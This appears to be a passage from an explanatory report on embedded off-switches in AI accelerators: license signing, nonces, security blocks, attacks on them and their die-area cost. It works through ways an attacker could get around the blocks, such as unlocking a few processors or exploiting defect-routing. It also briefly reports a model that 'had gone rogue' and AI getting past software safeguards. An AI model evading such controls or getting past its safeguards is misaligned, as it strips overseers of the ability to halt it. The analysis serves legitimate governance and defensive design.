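# Off-Switches Embedded in AI Accelerators: Design, Die-Area Cost, Attacks and Trust

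## What is an embedded off-switch, and why does it stop the chip by default?

An embedded off-switch is circuitry inside an AI chip that stops the chip unless valid authorization keeps arriving. If the authorizations end, the chip uses up its remaining allowance and halts, so nobody has to find it or send it a command. The most complete public design, James Petrie's *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025), proposes scattering thousands of small circuits, which Petrie calls security blocks, across each chip. Each block controls some routine work that the chip can't do without. The authorizer is the party whose keys can produce an authorization, such as a national regulator or several countries acting together. Each authorization is a license for a limited amount of use.

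Petrie had in mind a chip that nobody can find, reach or send a message to. Most of what looks odd about the design follows from that.

### Dies, gates and firmware

An AI accelerator, such as Nvidia's H100, is a chip built to train or run AI models. Its circuits lie on a die, a single piece of silicon, and are built from transistors, which are electrically controlled switches. The H100 has 80 billion transistors. A few transistors wired together make a logic gate, which takes in ones and zeros and outputs a one or a zero by a fixed rule. An AND gate, for instance, outputs a one only if both of its inputs are one. Gates are combined into circuits that add numbers or route data from one part of the die to another.

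An off-switch could be built into a chip's gates or into its firmware, the low-level software stored on a device that runs its basic functions. The manufacturer can replace firmware after the sale but can't change the gates, so a firmware switch could be added to chips that customers already own. However, anyone who can load firmware without the switch, such as a version from before the switch existed, can remove it. Chipmakers guard against this by having the chip start only with firmware that carries their signature and a recent enough version number. To remove a switch made of gates, an attacker has to interfere with the silicon itself.

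### Signatures, nonces and replay

A license is useful only if the authorizer can make it, the chip can check it and nobody else can forge it. Digital signatures meet all three needs. The authorizer has two linked numbers, a private key that it keeps secret and a public key that anyone may see. It uses the private key to calculate a signature for a message. Anyone with the public key can then check whether the signature matches the message, and the check fails if even one digit of the message has changed. In Petrie's main design the chip stores only the public key, so a thief who reads everything on the die still can't forge a license.

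The chip must reject reused licenses as well as forged ones. Suppose a signed license reads "run for one million operations". The owner could save the file and feed it to the chip again every day, which is called a replay attack. The usual defense is a nonce, a number used once. Suppose the chip generates the number 4471 and sends it to the authorizer, who signs "run for one million operations, request 4471". The chip checks the signature and the number, then adds a million operations to its allowance. Next time the chip generates 9032, so it rejects the old license even though the signature is still valid. If the owner changes 4471 to 9032 in the old license, the signature no longer matches. Real nonces are far longer than four digits, so the chance of a repeat is negligible.

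A chip could instead keep a record of which licenses it has used. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) uses this approach. Each license has an ID number, and the chip accepts only numbers higher than the last one it recorded. This works as long as the owner cannot restore the chip's memory to an earlier state. The nonce doesn't need such a memory, but it requires a trustworthy source of random numbers.

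The license can be a very small file. Petrie's 2024 example names one chip and allows it 10^15 clock cycles, the ticks that pace a chip's work. At an assumed 1.5 billion cycles a second, the chip could run for a little under eight days (own calculation: 10^15 ÷ (1.5 × 10^9) ≈ 667,000 seconds).

### Three ways to stop a chip

Cutting the power is the obvious way to stop a chip, and often the best. Petrie grants that direct physical control of data centers is the most straightforward way to govern AI hardware. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, likewise judge that shutting down AI systems is relatively simple while they remain inside data centers, provided the authorities know where the hardware is. Someone also has to be able to enter the building or persuade the power company, which is harder in a country that doesn't want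 the chips turned off.

An "off" command requires no visit. The chip runs normally until it receives a message telling it to stop, and a signature or shared secret shows that the message is genuine. *Hardware-Enforced AI Kill-Switch via Trusted Monitor* (Forzani, 2026), a Princeton senior thesis, describes such a switch. A trusted monitor outside the chip sends a trigger, a small circuit on the chip checks it, and the chip then slows or stops. The switch is meant for cases where an AI model has got past its software safeguards but the machine's operators still want control. Because the operators want the switch to work, the trigger can be expected to reach the chip.

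Cutting the power and sending an "off" command both fail if a thief hides the accelerators and keeps them offline. Suppose a rack is stolen from a warehouse and now runs in a metal-lined room with no internet connection. Nobody can cut the rack's power without knowing where it is, and a command can't reach it because the thief has left it unplugged from the network and the metal blocks radio signals. The thief needs no chip engineering skill to do this.

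When authorization expires unless it is renewed, the chip stops by default. Engineers call such a control a deadman's switch. Like the pedal that a train driver must keep pressed, it stops the machine when an expected signal fails to arrive. Petrie chose it because a thief can easily block an "off" command by hiding the chip, shielding it and keeping it offline. To keep a chip with a deadman's switch running, the thief must either obtain a genuine license or defeat the circuits that require one. The allowance in Petrie's design also starts at zero each time the chip powers on. Thieves have to unplug accelerators to carry them away, so the stolen chips would have no allowance when they are powered on again.

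None of this requires the chip to be online, and the arrangement is commonly called *offline licensing*. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out that a chip can check a license locally and receive the next one by physical delivery. At a data center with no outside connection, staff could carry the nonces out on a storage device and bring the licenses back the same way.

The arrangement has two drawbacks. It is slow, because a chip keeps running until its current license is used up, and Petrie suggests licenses that last for days. It also stops chips regardless of why a new license fails to arrive, so a lost key or a severed cable stops an honest owner's chips as well as a thief's.

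### What proponents want it for

Theft is the clearest case, because the rightful owner wants the stolen chips to be useless and the thief is not entitled to a license. Petrie wrote in 2024 that such chips "would not function for long". This might deter thieves who know about it, though the sources don't measure that effect.

Diversion is harder to stop than theft. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips, above all to China, but *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), reported that smuggling was already happening. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) recommends considering licenses for chips sold into countries with a high risk of theft or re-export. But unlike the owner of a stolen chip, the approved buyer of a diverted chip may be part of the scheme and keep applying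 for licenses. The random number generated by the chip doesn't show where the chip is. In the firmware paper, Petrie proposed that regulators visit and stop licensing any chips they find missing. CNAS also called for a way to track who owns each chip. The off-switch lets regulators act on what they learn from records and inspections, but does little to enforce export controls without them.

The same holds, on a larger scale, for agreements between states. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) note that a government may see an advantage in breaking such an agreement, so the others will want evidence rather than promises. They prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centers, because hidden sites are hard to detect, many small sites can increasingly train one model together, and the chip supply chain is narrow enough to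 monitor. An off-switch would add a penalty, since the chips of a state that left the agreement would stop working once their licenses ran out. The parties could also require several signatures on every license, so that no single government could approve use alone. Unfortunately, the off-switch would then face its strongest opponent, a state that possesses the chips and has laboratories to work on them. Petrie treats defense against such a state as the ambitious goal, and the primary goal as stopping a well-funded private group from secretly unlocking chips in large numbers.

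The last purpose is to halt dangerous AI. If developers found that a common way of building AI systems led to catastrophe, authorizers could withhold licenses from everyone at once. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes offline licensing as a "pause button" that would work even on chips already delivered. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) uses "Off Switch" more broadly, for all the technical, legal and institutional means by which humanity could halt AI development on demand. A circuit in the chip would be one of those means.

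A chip switch is much better suited to a planned halt of large training projects, which take many chips and a lot of time, than to an emergency. An AI system that is attacking a network could keep running until its hardware's licenses expired, and the data center's owner could cut the power sooner. Barnett and colleagues think it might be impossible to shut down a system that had spread to personal computers, and a switch in data-center accelerators would not affect those copies. It also would not affect accelerators sold before the switch existed.

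### Other things called kill switches

The "kill switches" in the news in 2026 mostly act on models and agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own), not on chips. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, OpenAI's responders must pause a suspicious agent's activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes, and Salesforce's MuleSoft has a product that blocks the credentials an agent needs. A bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), would require the largest AI companies to be able to stop running a model, cut off its users and shut it down. It would also let the Secretary of Homeland Security order such steps after a serious incident. It does not require a switch in the chip. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, proposed the bill in July, days after OpenAI announced that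 one of its models had gone rogue, as Rozen (2026) reported in *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers*.

### From a license to thousands of blocks

Public proposals for licensing AI chips go back to January 2024, when CNAS outlined a security module on each data-center chip that would block operation without a current license. A RAND report that year called a similar scheme "Offline Licensing." According to the summary in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), RAND's version would cut a chip to 1% of its performance when the license expired. In April 2024, Petrie worked out how to implement licensing in firmware alone. Public documents suggested that the H100 already had the necessary security features, and Petrie thought chips with those features could support licensing within a year, but conceded that physical attacks could defeat it. In August, *Interim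 Report* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) proposed a more flexible mechanism, built around a separate secure processor that monitors what goes into and out of the accelerator.

All of these designs put the decision to run in one place, or a few. The design in the September 2025 paper spreads it across the die. An attacker usually has to break a computer's defenses only once. Petrie hopes to make an attacker defeat many blocks instead, because breaking one would gain almost nothing while thousands of others kept withholding their share of the chip's work.

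No accelerator with such blocks is publicly known to have been built. Petrie's paper gives a design and estimates, many of them taken from published circuits for the individual parts. Ansari's April 2026 review of 20 ways to govern AI through hardware classes embedded off-switches as technically plausible but without a working prototype. Forzani's switch is the closest public design with tested circuit code, but it works by the opposite principle and exists only as code for two GPU designs. Cruder forms of hardware licensing are on sale, and Ansari mentions Intel On Demand, a commercial scheme for unlocking chip features. Building security blocks into an accelerator would require the cooperation of a company that designs accelerators, and NVIDIA opposes kill switches in its chips as "single points of failure".

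## How does a security block decide whether the chip may run?

As Petrie describes it, a security block does its share of the chip's work only while its usage allowance is above zero. Each block keeps its own allowance, so the chip has no central yes-or-no signal for an attacker to forge.

### From nonce to license

In Petrie's main design, each security block starts by generating a 128-bit random number, called a nonce. The block has its own random number generator, built around a ring oscillator, a loop of gates whose output keeps flipping between zero and one. Physical noise makes the timing of the flips slightly irregular, so a circuit that samples the loop gets unpredictable bits. To guard against a biased generator, a designer could combine the outputs of several generators with XOR, a gate that outputs a one only when its two inputs differ. If the generators are independent, the combined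 bits are unpredictable as long as the bits from at least one generator are.

The chip then sends the nonce to the authorizer, probably through the owner. If the authorizer approves, it returns a signed license, which the block checks before raising the allowance. Each block generates its own nonce, so a chip with 10,000 blocks needs 10,000 licenses at each renewal.

The check uses ECDSA, a widely used signature method based on arithmetic with points on a curve. Everyone knows a starting point, G. Adding G to itself d times gives another point, Q = dG. The number d is the private key and Q is the public key, and the method is secure only if recovering d from Q is infeasible. To sign a message, which ECDSA first turns into a number z, the authorizer picks a fresh secret number k and calculates two values:

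- r, the horizontal coordinate of the point kG
- s = (z + rd) / k

The arithmetic wraps around at a fixed large number, as hours do on a clock face, so the division gives a whole number. The pair (r, s) is the signature. The block has z, r, s, G and Q, but not d or k. It calculates the point (z/s)G + (r/s)Q and accepts the license if the horizontal coordinate of that point is r. Since Q = dG, the sum equals ((z + rd)/s)G, which is kG. A different nonce gives a different z, so the check fails. The circuit can be small and slow because it has to do this only once per license.

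The manufacturer would hardwire the public key into each block. Petrie prefers this to antifuses, which someone would have to write after manufacture and could write incorrectly, by accident or on purpose. The drawback is that nobody could change the key later.

Two more conditions are implicit in the design. The block has to discard a nonce once it has accepted a license for it, so that the owner can't submit the same license again. The size of the increase has to be either part of the signed message or fixed in the circuit, so that the owner can't turn a one-day license into a one-year license.

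### A day in the life of the allowance

Petrie gives the allowance four rules:

1. It starts at zero whenever the chip powers on.
2. A valid license raises it by a specified amount.
3. Each operation that the block performs lowers it by one.
4. At zero, the block stops performing its essential logic, the ordinary chip function that it controls.

Suppose a block performs one addition per tick on a chip running at 1.8 billion ticks a second, roughly the speed of an H100. A full day of work takes about 1.6 × 10^14 units of allowance (1.8 × 10^9 × 86,400 seconds, own calculation). A 47-bit counter reaches only 1.4 × 10^14, so the block needs a 48-bit counter, which reaches 2.8 × 10^14, enough for about 43 hours at full speed.

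Suppose the operator switches the chip on at midnight. The allowance is zero, so the block adds nothing. It draws a nonce and receives a license for one day's work within moments. By noon it has used half of its allowance, with 7.8 × 10^13 units left, and then the power fails. When the chip restarts, the allowance is zero again, and the midnight license is useless because its nonce is gone. The owner has lost half a day's authorization. The block draws a new nonce, and the chip does no work until the authorizer answers.

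The authorizer cannot distinguish this case from an owner who is stocking up, because both send a second request at noon and the random number doesn't show whether the chip has restarted. After a second license, an owner who had not restarted the chip would hold a day and a half of allowance. The counter's width limits such hoarding to 43 hours in this example. The counter should also stop at its maximum. An ordinary binary counter returns to zero when it overflows, so an honest owner who loaded two one-day licenses in a row would end up with less than five hours (own calculation: 2 × 1.56 × 10^14 − 2.81 × 10^14 ≈ 3 × 10^13 units).

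The allowance falls only when the block does work, so a one-day license lasts ten days if the block is busy on one tick in ten, and a chip that sits idle with the power on keeps its allowance indefinitely. An authorizer that stops issuing licenses therefore knows how many more operations the chips can perform but not when they will stop. Allowances also run down at different speeds across blocks, since a router on a busy path handles far more traffic than an adder that few programs use. Licenses have to be large enough for the busiest block, which leaves the less busy ones with more than they need.

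### What a block withholds

A security block can gate almost any essential function. Petrie suggests addition and data routing. In the simplest example, the block is a switch that reads the first bit of a data packet's address and sends the packet left for a zero and right for a one. When the allowance runs out, the switch stops forwarding packets.

This freedom helps the chip's designers, who have to get each signal from one stage of a circuit to the next within a single tick. Some stages use nearly the whole tick, but the designers can put the blocks in stages that have time to spare, so the extra gates needn't slow the chip down.

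The block should also perform the function itself. If it only sent a "go" signal to an adder elsewhere on the die, an attacker could fake the signal without touching the block. If the block contains the adder, an attacker who cuts out the block loses the adder too. The obvious place to interfere is then the connection between the counter and the adder inside the block. Petrie would therefore put the security transistors right beside the essential ones, so that anyone who edits the circuit risks breaking the function they want to use.

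An individual block is still not very strong. Ansari says the design's strength is redundancy and its weakness is physical exposure, because the blocks are spread across the chip with no single tamper-proof boundary around them. The protection has to come from the number of blocks and their placement.

### Carrying nonces and licenses

The chip needs a component to collect the nonces, send them out and deliver each license to the right block. Petrie suggests a microcontroller, a small processor that handles housekeeping, such as the ones in Nvidia's chips that use the open RISC-V instruction set. An Nvidia chipset typically contains 10 to 40 of these, for jobs that include power management and security, according to RISC-V International's *How NVIDIA Shipped One Billion RISC-V Cores In 2024* (2025).

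The microcontroller doesn't have to be trustworthy, because the block itself draws the nonce and checks the signature. If an owner who has completely taken over the microcontroller alters a nonce on the way out, the authorizer signs the wrong number and the block rejects the license. The block also rejects a license that is altered, old or meant for another block. Delivering nothing doesn't add to the allowance either.

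However, malicious software on the microcontroller could still stop an honest owner's chip by discarding licenses. It could also hide stolen data in the outgoing nonces, since encrypted data looks like random numbers. Petrie acknowledges this concern, especially for data centers with no outside connection, and estimates the output at about 10 kilobytes. That is consistent with a chip that has roughly 1,000 blocks. At 16 bytes per nonce, 10,000 blocks would send out 160 kilobytes (own calculation).

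The microcontroller also has to run while every allowance is zero, or a chip that had just powered on couldn't request a license. The blocks therefore can't gate the path that carries nonces and licenses. Designers would have to make sure this path is too slow and too limited for AI work.

### Could a nonce repeat?

If a block draws a nonce that the authorizer has already signed, the old license works again. It doesn't matter which block the license was for, because the main design ties a license to a number and not to a particular block. The chance of a match therefore depends on how many licenses exist for all chips with the same public key. Petrie assumes a million chips, two licenses per block per day and five years of use:

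- Past licenses: 10^4 blocks × 10^6 chips × 2 a day × 365 days × 5 years ≈ 3.6 × 10^13
- Possible nonces: 2^128 ≈ 3.4 × 10^38
- Chance that a new nonce matches a past license: 3.6 × 10^13 ÷ 3.4 × 10^38 ≈ 10^-25

The footnote with this calculation multiplies by 10^3 blocks per chip, but its total of 3.6 × 10^13 licenses is correct only for 10^4 blocks. With 10^3 blocks, the chance would be ten times smaller, which makes no practical difference.

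An attacker can try repeatedly, because a restarted chip draws new nonces. But even if all million chips drew a fresh nonce in every block once a second, the first match would take about 30 million years on average (own calculation: about 10^25 draws at 10^10 a second take 10^15 seconds). This assumes that all 128 bits are unpredictable, so the weak point is the nonce generator rather than the length of the nonce.

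### Every block, or most of them?

Petrie gives two different accounts of how many security blocks an attacker must get around. In the introduction it is "every single security block", but in the description of the design it is only "the majority". Petrie argues in both places that a chip with any broken part produces faulty results, which fits "every" better than "the majority".

Research on defective accelerators lends this some support. In *Analyzing and Mitigating the Impact of Permanent Faults on a Systolic Array* (2018), Zhang, Gu and colleagues simulated a chip modeled on Google's TPU, with a grid of about 65,000 units that multiply and add, and fixed signals inside some of the units at zero or one. With four faulty units, the accuracy of a speech-recognition network fell from 74% to 40%. The faults often hit the leading digits of a result, so the errors were large. If locked blocks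 did similar damage, an attacker who missed a handful of them would have a chip that made large errors.

Zhang and colleagues also worked around the faults by adding a bypass to each unit, skipping the faulty units and retraining the network to do without them. With half of the units faulty, accuracy fell by only 0.1% on the speech task and 8% on an image-recognition task. *Algorithmic Strategies for Sustainable Reuse of Neural Network Accelerators with Permanent Faults* (2024) describes how to compensate in software, without a bypass, for certain faults in which a single bit is stuck, for instance by rescaling the numbers that pass through the faulty part. The 2018 networks were tiny by current standards, and a block that withholds a whole addition does more damage than a stuck bit, but a chip with dead parts may still be useful.

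On a modern GPU, an attacker has the easier option of unlocking only a few processors and running jobs on those. This could work because most of the chip consists of copies of the same processor, and ordinary software can already confine a job to some of them. The main version of the H100 has 132 of these processors, which NVIDIA (2022) calls streaming multiprocessors. NVIDIA's *Green Contexts*, a programming guide, includes an example that reserves 16 processors for one job and 8 for another. The operator of an MI455X, a 2026 accelerator from AMD, can divide it at startup into as many as eight partitions, each with its own share of the memory.

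How many blocks the attacker has to defeat then depends on their placement. A block inside a processor protects only that processor, while a block on a path that every job must use protects the whole chip. Suppose a manufacturer puts 50 blocks in each of the 144 processors on an H100 die, 12 of which it switches off before sale, and the other 2,800 of its 10,000 blocks on shared paths. The attacker has to defeat all 2,800 shared blocks plus 50 for each processor (own calculation):

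| Processors unlocked | Share of the 132 in use | Blocks to defeat |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8% | 2,850 |
| 33 | 25% | 4,450 |
| 66 | 50% | 6,100 |
| 132 | 100% | 9,400 |

In this layout, an attacker can unlock a quarter of the chip's processors by defeating fewer than half of the blocks. If the manufacturer had put all 10,000 blocks inside the processors, defeating about 70 would be enough to unlock one processor. So the attacker has to defeat every block on the paths that a job uses, but those may be far fewer than a majority of the chip's blocks.

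However, an attacker gains almost nothing by defeating most of the blocks at random. If each attempt succeeded 99% of the time, independently of the others, the chance of defeating all 2,800 shared blocks would be less than one in a trillion (own calculation: 0.99^2,800 ≈ 6 × 10^-13). This calculation would not apply if every block had the same flaw, because one method would then defeat them all.

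Paths that the whole chip shares may be hard to find. The H100, for example, has ten memory controllers, and an attacker might need only one of them to work. Petrie proposes auditing the layout to make sure that several blocks gate every path for computation and data, but several is far fewer than thousands. A manufacturer would need to report the smallest number of blocks an attacker must defeat to use a worthwhile fraction of the chip, because the total for the die doesn't show this.

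### Chips with units switched off

Manufacturers routinely sell large chips with some units switched off, because a big die is likely to have a defect somewhere. NVIDIA enables 132 of the 144 processors on the full H100 die in the main version and 114 in the version for standard expansion slots. Its newer B200 uses 74 of the 80 processors on each die, according to Chips and Cheese's *AMD’s CDNA 4 Architecture Announcement*. AMD builds 36 compute units on each compute die of its MI350 series and activates 32. AMD's chief architect explained in Chips and Cheese's *AMD's Freshly-baked MI350* that the other four increase the share of dies the company can sell.

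In the layout above, the 12 disabled processors of an H100 contain 600 security blocks, and the 30 disabled processors of the expansion-slot version contain 1,500. Those blocks would never receive a license. This is harmless in Petrie's design, because an unlicensed block stops only its own work, which a disabled processor isn't doing anyway, and the chip never checks how many blocks are authorized. The microcontroller would need to know which blocks are active, and the authorizer would have to expect different numbers of requests from different versions of a chip.

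Sometimes the defect will be in a security block. Cerebras' *100x Defect Tolerance* (2025) cites a rate of about 0.001 defects per square millimeter for a recent manufacturing process at TSMC, which makes the H100. The H100 die measures 814 square millimeters, and Petrie estimates that 10,000 blocks would cover about 0.5% of it. At that rate, roughly one chip in 250 would have a defect in a security block (own calculation: 814 × 0.005 × 0.001 ≈ 0.004 defects per chip).

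If the broken block is inside a processor, the manufacturer can switch off that processor and use a spare. A broken block on a shared path may make the whole chip unusable, which would happen to about one chip in 900 in the layout above. The manufacturer could save those chips by adding a fuse that makes a broken block let everything through. But working blocks would have the same fuse, and an attacker could use it to disable the switch. So broken blocks have to fail shut, even though this wastes some good silicon.

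Chips that route around defects are harder to gate. Cerebras makes a processor from an entire wafer, the disc of silicon that other companies cut into separate dies. The processor has 970,000 small cores, of which 900,000 are active, and the system routes data around any core it detects as defective. *Ouroboros* (2026), a proposed wafer-scale chip for running language models, would move a failed core's work to neighboring cores in the middle of a job.

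On such a chip, the repair system could treat a locked core as a broken one and route work around it. While every core is locked, there is nowhere to send the work. But once an attacker has unlocked a few, the repair system might find them and use them automatically. With 10,000 blocks, there would also be only one for every 97 cores. The designers would need either far more blocks or blocks in the network that connects the cores, placed where the repair system couldn't route around them.

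## How much of the chip would the switch take up, and what else would it cost?

Petrie estimates that 10,000 security blocks would take up about 0.5% of an H100. That is in the right range but probably too low, because it is based on a circuit that does only part of a license check. A block that does the whole check, with keys of the length now common, would be roughly two to four times as large. Even then, the silicon would cost only a few dollars per chip. Design, timing and testing could easily cost more than the silicon, but nobody has measured those costs for this design.

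### The published estimate

The estimate takes three steps:

- A compact circuit for elliptic-curve arithmetic has about 9,000 gates. At four transistors per gate that makes 36,000 transistors, which Petrie rounds up to 40,000 per block.
- 10,000 blocks × 40,000 transistors = 400 million transistors.
- 400 million ÷ the H100's 80 billion = 0.5%.

If the blocks are packed as densely as the rest of the chip, they occupy about 4.1 of the die's 814 square millimeters (own calculation: 814 × 0.005). Each block would be a square about 20 micrometers on a side.

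Rounding up leaves 4,000 transistors for everything in the block besides the elliptic-curve circuit. A flip-flop, the usual circuit for storing one bit, takes up about as much room as five simple gates, so storing a 128-bit nonce and a 48-bit allowance in flip-flops would take the space of about 3,500 transistors (own calculation: 176 bits × 5 gates × 4 transistors). That leaves little room for the logic that lowers the allowance and the adder that the block controls. The random number generator would add little, because the ring oscillator that Petrie cites has only 70 transistors.

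### What 9,000 gates can do

The figure of 9,000 gates comes from Wenger and Hutter (2011), *A Hardware Processor Supporting Elliptic Curve Cryptography for Less than 9 kGEs*. A kGE is a thousand gate equivalents, and a circuit's size in gate equivalents is its area divided by the area of one four-transistor NAND gate. The processor measures 8,958 gate equivalents and takes 285,000 clock cycles to do a point multiplication, which adds a point on the curve to itself a given number of times.

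Checking an ECDSA signature takes two point multiplications, some further arithmetic on large numbers and usually a hash, which condenses the message into the number z. The processor also works with 163-bit numbers, which are shorter than the 256-bit numbers in common use today. The best known general attack on a curve takes about as many steps as the square root of the number of points, so roughly 2^81 steps for a 163-bit curve and 2^128 for a 256-bit one.

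A second paper from the same year, Wenger and Hutter's *Exploring the Design Space of Prime Field vs. Binary Field ECC-Hardware Implementations* (2011), gives the size of a circuit that does the whole check. For a 192-bit curve, it comes to 15,747 gate equivalents:

- 4,066 for the processor
- 7,589 for the program it runs
- 4,088 for its working memory

This includes SHA-1, a hash function that is now obsolete. A similar 191-bit circuit, built on a different kind of arithmetic, takes 16,618. The extra functions make less difference than one might expect because the small processor does the hashing and additional arithmetic in software, so they mostly make the program longer.

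Going from 192 to 256 bits would enlarge the circuit again, to between 17,000 and 23,000 gate equivalents (own calculation: 4,066 + 7,589 to 13,492 + 5,451). The working memory would grow by a third, in line with the length of the numbers. The program could stay the same size, or it could grow by up to 78%, because it lists every step of a long multiplication and the number of steps rises with the square of the length.

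The type of memory makes a bigger difference. Wenger and Hutter used a RAM macro, a ready-made memory array that is much smaller than flip-flops storing the same number of bits, and they warn that other kinds of memory would change their results. An accelerator with 10,000 blocks would need 10,000 tiny arrays, each with its own control circuits. With flip-flops instead, a 256-bit block would take 30,000 to 36,000 gate equivalents (own calculation, again with five gates per bit).

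| Block | Gate equivalents | Share of an H100 with 10,000 blocks | Area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petrie's estimate | 10,000 (rounded up) | 0.5% | 4.1 mm² |
| Full check, 192-bit | 15,700 | 0.8% | 6.4 mm² |
| Full check, 256-bit, RAM macro | 17,000–23,000 | 0.9–1.2% | 7–9 mm² |
| Full check, 256-bit, flip-flops | 30,000–36,000 | 1.5–1.8% | 12–15 mm² |

The last three rows leave out the nonce generator, the allowance counter and the essential logic, which would add perhaps one or two thousand gate equivalents. They also leave out quantum-resistant signatures, which need larger circuits.

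The switch would be fast enough. Wenger and Hutter's 192-bit circuit checks a signature in 1.4 million clock cycles, and a 256-bit version might need 3.4 million. Even at a modest 100 million cycles a second, the 256-bit check would take 34 milliseconds (own calculation), and it would run only about once a day.

### Why a share of transistors is not a share of area

Dividing the switch's transistor count by the chip's gives the right share of the area only if the switch is as densely packed as the chip is on average. An H100 averages about 98 million transistors per square millimeter (own calculation: 80 billion transistors ÷ 814 mm²), but density varies widely between types of circuit. Memory arrays are tightly packed in regular grids. The circuits that send signals off the chip are less dense because they use large transistors. Ordinary logic also needs gaps to leave room for the wires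 above it.

The number of transistors in the block is itself a guess. Gate equivalents measure area, so multiplying them by four gives the number of transistors that would fit in that area if it held only NAND gates, but a real circuit has a mix of cells. A chip presented by Lan, of Singapore's Institute of Microelectronics, has only 657 gates, yet at 40 nanometers it covers 1,800 square micrometers, enough for more than 2,000 NAND gates.

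Nearly half of the 192-bit circuit is a program stored as a lookup table made of ordinary gates. Such tables need many crossing wires, so they may take up more area once laid out on the die. Wenger and Hutter also designed for a 130-nanometer process, and parts of a circuit shrink by different amounts on newer processes. In recent generations, I/O circuits and memory have shrunk less than logic. The percentages above could therefore be off by a third or more in either direction, and only a layout on a current process would narrow the range.

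### Comparison with a security chip in production

OpenTitan is an open-source root of trust, a small secure processor that checks a machine's firmware before letting it start. According to OpenTitan's website, chips with this design already ship in Chromebooks. OpenTitan's *CHIP_EARLGREY_ASIC Synthesis Results* (2024) put the whole chip at 4.3 million gate equivalents, about 480 times the circuit that Petrie cites. These figures come from design software, not finished silicon. Ten thousand copies would need 173 billion transistors, more than twice as many as an H100 has (own calculation: 4.34 million gate equivalents × 4 transistors each × 10,000 copies).

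Most of that difference comes from parts of OpenTitan unrelated to checking signatures, such as its general-purpose processor, its USB port and a good deal of memory. Memory and other special-purpose blocks account for about half of its area, according to lowRISC, the nonprofit that maintains the design. In *Unleashing OpenTitan's Potential*, Ciani et al. (2024) cut its main flash storage from 2 megabytes to 64 kilobytes to fit it into a research chip of 7.28 square millimeters, and OpenTitan was still the largest part of that chip.

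The individual parts make a better comparison:

| Part of OpenTitan | Gate equivalents |
|---|---|
| Coprocessor for public-key arithmetic | 392,000 |
| Random number source | 111,000 |
| AES encryption unit | 113,000 |
| Handler for signs of attack | 78,000 |

The coprocessor alone is 44 times as large as Wenger and Hutter's 163-bit processor, mainly because its designers wanted speed and support for several signature methods. Ciani et al. point out that a chip could omit the coprocessor and run the signature arithmetic more slowly in software on the main processor. A security block doesn't need to be fast, so it can be much smaller.

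The random number source is a more serious concern. Petrie allows 70 transistors for the oscillator, while OpenTitan uses 110,800 gate equivalents for the source and the circuits that test and process its output. If every block had a source of that size, the sources would take up 5.5% of an H100 (own calculation: 110,800 gate equivalents × 4 transistors × 10,000 blocks ÷ 80 billion transistors). Much simpler checks might be enough, and several blocks could share one source, though its failure would then affect all of them. The estimate has to include whatever checks the designers choose, and it currently includes none.

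Protection against tampering can take less area. *A 4.7-to-5.3Gbps Fault-Injection Attack Resistant AES-256 Engine* describes an encryption engine, made on the Intel 4 process, that repeats its calculations in a different form to catch deliberately induced errors. This protection adds 12% to the engine's area. If a signature checker needed a similar share, a 23,000-gate block would grow by fewer than 3,000 gates.

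### An AES core of 20 square micrometers

Petrie suggests giving some blocks a different method, so that one broken algorithm wouldn't unlock the whole chip. These blocks would use AES, a standard cipher, with a secret key that the authorizer also holds. The circuit needs protection against side-channel attacks, in which an attacker tries to work out the key from the block's power use or radio emissions. Petrie writes that a protected AES core takes up 20 square micrometers at 40 nanometers.

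An area of 20 square micrometers can't be right for an AES circuit. In an open 45-nanometer design kit that lowRISC uses, one NAND gate takes up 0.798 square micrometers, so 20 square micrometers would hold about 25 gates. AES works on blocks of 128 bits, and 25 gates couldn't store even one block. Lan's extremely compact AES chip takes up 90 times as much space, with no mention of side-channel protection.

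Petrie cites *A Compact AES Hardware Implementation Secure Against 1st-Order Side-Channel Attacks* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) for the figure. The paper's abstract reports at least 55% less area than the best earlier scheme of its kind, but gives no size in square micrometers. An error in the units or the decimal point seems the most likely explanation.

The error matters less than its size suggests, because AES is small. *A Cryptographic Processor for Low-Resource Devices* puts AES with 128-bit keys at 2,387 gate equivalents, which would take up about 1,900 square micrometers at 45 nanometers, close to Lan's result. If side-channel protection tripled that area, 10,000 cores would take up 0.36% of an H100, and about 28,000 would take up 1% (own calculation). So Petrie's claim that tens of thousands would fit in less than 1% of the die is still plausible, but the margin is small. Petrie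 also wants 256-bit keys, and each block would need antifuses to store its key.

### What the silicon costs

TSMC doesn't publish its wafer prices, so the dollar figures here are based on an assumed price of $20,000 per finished wafer. About 63 dies of the H100's size fit on a 300-millimeter wafer, so each would cost $317. The defect rate in the previous section implies that 44% of them have no defects. If the manufacturer could sell only those, each would cost $716. The true cost is between these two figures because the manufacturer also sells dies with some units disabled.

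The blocks would cost $1.60 to $3.60 per chip if they took up 0.5% of the die, and about $6 to $13 at 1.8%, the top of the range for a full 256-bit check (own calculation). Both amounts are tiny compared with the chip's selling price of tens of thousands of dollars.

The leading accelerators of 2026 are larger. A round example is a chip with 320 billion transistors, four times as many as the H100, on two dies of 800 square millimeters each, made from wafers assumed to cost $30,000. If the chip still had 10,000 blocks of Petrie's size, they would make up 0.125% of it and cost $1 to $3. But a bigger chip has more processors for an attacker to unlock separately, so the manufacturer might want four times as many blocks. With the largest version of the block, 40,000 would take up 1.8% of the chip and cost $17 to $38 (own calculation).

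The cost is higher if the die has no spare room, because designers would have to remove something useful to fit the blocks. Lithography machines can print at most about 858 square millimeters in one exposure, and the H100 is already close to that. If losing 1.8% of the area meant losing 1.8% of the performance, and the chip sold for $30,000, the blocks would cost $540 per chip in lost value. At 0.5%, they would cost $150. These estimates are probably too high, since no die is perfectly full and designers could fit some blocks into gaps. Still, they are a better guide to what a chipmaker would object to than the price of the silicon.

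### Wiring, timing and layout

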